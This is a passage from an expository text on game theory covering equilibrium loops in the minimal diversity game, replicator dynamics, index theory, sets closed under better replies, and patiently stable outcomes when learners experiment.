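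This is a case of the minimal diversity game that Balkenborg and Vermeulen (2016) introduce in *Where Strategic and Evolutionary Stability Depart*. One equilibrium has both players choosing each machine with probability $\tfrac13$. In all the others, the players never use the same machine. Six of these are pure. Since the third machine is always free, either player can move to it at no cost, and any mixture of the old and new machines is an equilibrium too. These mixtures form six edges, which join the pure equilibria in a closed loop:

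$$(A,B)\to(A,C)\to(B,C)\to(B,A)\to(C,A)\to(C,B)\to(A,B).$$

At each point on the loop, at most one player randomizes, so every point is weakly stable. The equal mixture is not weakly stable, because two randomizing players share each machine. The replicator dynamics therefore lead to the loop from almost every starting point, by the theorem for linear congestion games.

Which point they reach depends on the start. Suppose player 1 uses only A and C, with probability $u$ of C, and player 2 uses only B and C, with probability $v$ of C. Then

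$$\dot u=-u(1-u)v,\qquad \dot v=-v(1-v)u,$$

and the ratio $(1-u)/(1-v)$ never changes. If $u=0.3$ and $v=0.2$, player 2 ends up always choosing B, while player 1 keeps choosing A with probability $0.7/0.8=0.875$ and C otherwise. Once player 2 has left C, player 1 has no reason to move any further. Players who learn in this way can thus settle on a mixed equilibrium, although no single point on the loop attracts a positive share of starts.

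The loop also survives trembles. With trembles, the players still have a common payoff, so any profile that maximizes it under the constraints is an equilibrium. When the trembles are small, such a profile lies near the loop, so the loop contains a KM-stable set. But the loop's Euler characteristic is $6-6=0$, and its index is also $0$, which leaves index $+1$ for the equal mixture that learners abandon. According to McLennan, Balkenborg and Vermeulen proved that the loop is not stable in Mertens's sense.

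A tiny payoff change can remove every equilibrium near the loop. For example, suppose the machines are arranged in a circle, A, B, C and back to A, and each player gets a bonus $e>0$ for choosing the machine just before the other player's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | $1+e$, 1 | 1, $1+e$ |
| B | 1, $1+e$ | 0, 0 | $1+e$, 1 |
| C | $1+e$, 1 | 1, $1+e$ | 0, 0 |

At (A,B), player 2 now prefers C. At (A,C), player 1 prefers B, and so on along the arrows. In any equilibrium, both players must use all three machines. If player 2 never chooses C, then C is strictly better than B for player 1, who therefore never chooses B. By the same reasoning, player 2 then never chooses A, player 1 never chooses C, and player 2 never chooses B, which leaves player 2 with no machine. The only equilibrium is the equal mixture, which is far from the loop.

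Play that starts near the loop still stays near it after the change, but now keeps moving around it. Under the replicator dynamics, the players spend most of their time close to one or another of the six pure profiles, and each stay is longer than the last. With $e=0.01$, each stay is eventually about 102 times as long as the one before. The game no longer has an equilibrium in which the players use separate machines, but someone who watched for a while would probably conclude that they had settled on one.

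Adding a fourth identical machine reverses the result. The equilibria in which the players use separate machines then form a surface with 12 pure points, 24 edges and 14 faces, shaped like a sphere. Its Euler characteristic is $12-24+14=2$, so its index is 2, and after any small payoff change the game still has an equilibrium near the surface.

Sets of equilibria that attract learners can have much more complicated shapes. Balkenborg and Vermeulen (2012), in *Universality of Nash Components*, studied games in which players have two strategies each and all receive the same payoff, either 0 or 1. They showed that the set of profiles where everyone is sure to get 1 is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics. With a suitable game, this set can have the shape of any connected set built from points, segments, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Its index equals its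 Euler characteristic, which can be any integer, so the index $+1$ principle does not extend to sets.

### Sets closed under better replies

The link to payoff changes is simple for sets that attract learners and have no holes. In *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games*, Victor Boone and Panayotis Mertikopoulos (2023) studied sets formed by choosing some pure strategies for each player and allowing every mixture of them. They found that such a set is stable and attracting under regularized learning if and only if it is closed under better replies.

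"Strategic stability" in their title refers to this closure property, not to the 1986 definition. A set is closed under better replies if, starting from any profile in the set, a player who switches to a strategy outside it always gets a lower payoff. The definition doesn't involve trembles or payoff changes. The set may contain profiles that are not equilibria, and play need not settle on one profile once inside. A single pure profile is closed exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. The whole strategy space is always closed, because no strategy lies outside it.

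Every set of this kind contains equilibria that survive small payoff changes. Strategies outside the set are worse by at least some fixed amount at every profile in it, so they remain worse after a small enough payoff change. If they are deleted from the changed game, any equilibrium of what remains is also an equilibrium of the whole changed game, because no player would want to switch to a deleted strategy. Norman describes a similar result from 1995, in which Klaus Ritzberger and Jörgen Weibull showed that such a set contains a KM-stable set if it is asymptotically stable under every rule in a certain class.

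The guarantee is weak if the smallest closed set is large. In the three-machine game, a closed set that contains (A,B) must also contain C for both players, since either can move to the free machine without lowering their payoff. It must then contain B for player 1, who is willing to choose it when player 2 is on C, and A for player 2 by the same reasoning. The only closed set is therefore the whole strategy space, so the theorem provides no evidence that learners end up on the loop.

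Balkenborg and Schlag (2007), in *On the evolutionary selection of sets of Nash equilibria*, use a weaker condition that does identify the loop. They call a set of equilibria a strict equilibrium set if a player who switches from one best reply to another never leaves the set. For the replicator dynamics, a connected, closed set of rest points that contains a pure profile is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict equilibrium set. On the loop, the only best replies are the machines that the other player does not use, and moving between them keeps play on the loop. Deviating from the set lowers a player's payoff, but drifting within it does not, and the small bonus $e$ turns that drift into a steady circulation.

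### Learners who experiment

The theorems about myopic adjustment assume that players never knowingly accept a lower payoff. Real learners might do so to find out how others would respond. Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022), in *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models*, study large populations of patient players who start with beliefs about how their opponents play and update those beliefs by Bayes' rule. New players constantly replace old ones. A profile is patiently stable if it describes the steady state of such populations when the players live a very long time and care a great deal about the future.

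In one of their examples, player 1 can stay out or enter in one of two ways. If player 1 enters, player 2 replies without seeing which way player 1 chose.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| In2 | 2, 1 | −5, −1 |
| In1 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In1 is strictly dominated by Out, so we can delete it under Kohlberg and Mertens's iterated dominance requirement. L is then better than R whenever player 1 enters, so player 1 should choose In2. Forward induction leads to the same conclusion. Yet Clark and colleagues prove that (Out, R) is patiently stable.

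The reason is that a newcomer can experiment with In1 and lose little. Both ways of entering reveal how player 2 replies, but In1 always loses 1, while In2 loses 5 if the reply is R. A newcomer who thinks that L has probability below $\tfrac47$ therefore expects to do better with In1 than with In2. If most experimenters choose In1, players in the second role learn that R is the right reply to entry. The experimenters then observe R and stay out afterwards. A dominated strategy can thus keep affecting play because some people have a good reason to use it.

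This outcome is not stable under payoff changes. If player 2 gets a tiny bonus at (Out, L), R can be a best reply only if player 1 sometimes chooses In1, which never happens in equilibrium. All the equilibria in which player 1 stays out therefore disappear. Demichelis and Ritzberger's theorem does not apply, because a player who tries In1 gives up current payoff for information, which a myopic adjustment dynamic does not allow.

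A strategy that nobody uses can still affect what people learn. Clark and colleagues describe a three-player game in which player 2 can enter in two ways. One is worse than the other and no more informative, so no player 2 ever chooses it. But player 3 sees player 2 enter only when players 1 and 2 both experiment in the same match, and player 2 has little reason to experiment because the chance to do so rarely comes up. Most people in the role of player 3 therefore never get enough evidence to correct a mistaken belief that entrants use the worse strategy. They keep choosing the reply that deters entry, and players 1 and 2 stay out.

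Learning and strategic stability are closer in signalling games, where both select similar intuitive equilibria. They differ on invariance, the requirement that a solution depend only on the reduced payoff table. Replacing a game tree with its payoff table can change the patiently stable profiles, but merging two consecutive decisions by the same player does not, because everyone still observes the same things.

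Suppose three players move in turn, each can drop out and end the game, and all of them pass under backward induction. If the first player usually drops out, the second seldom gets to move and may not find it worthwhile to test what the third would do. It is then patiently stable for the first two players to drop out. If all three instead choose their strategies at once and see one another's choices afterwards, the second player learns without experimenting that the third passes, and only the outcome in which everyone passes is patiently stable. The game tree and the payoff table are equivalent for learners only if the table comes with a description of what each player observes after each round.
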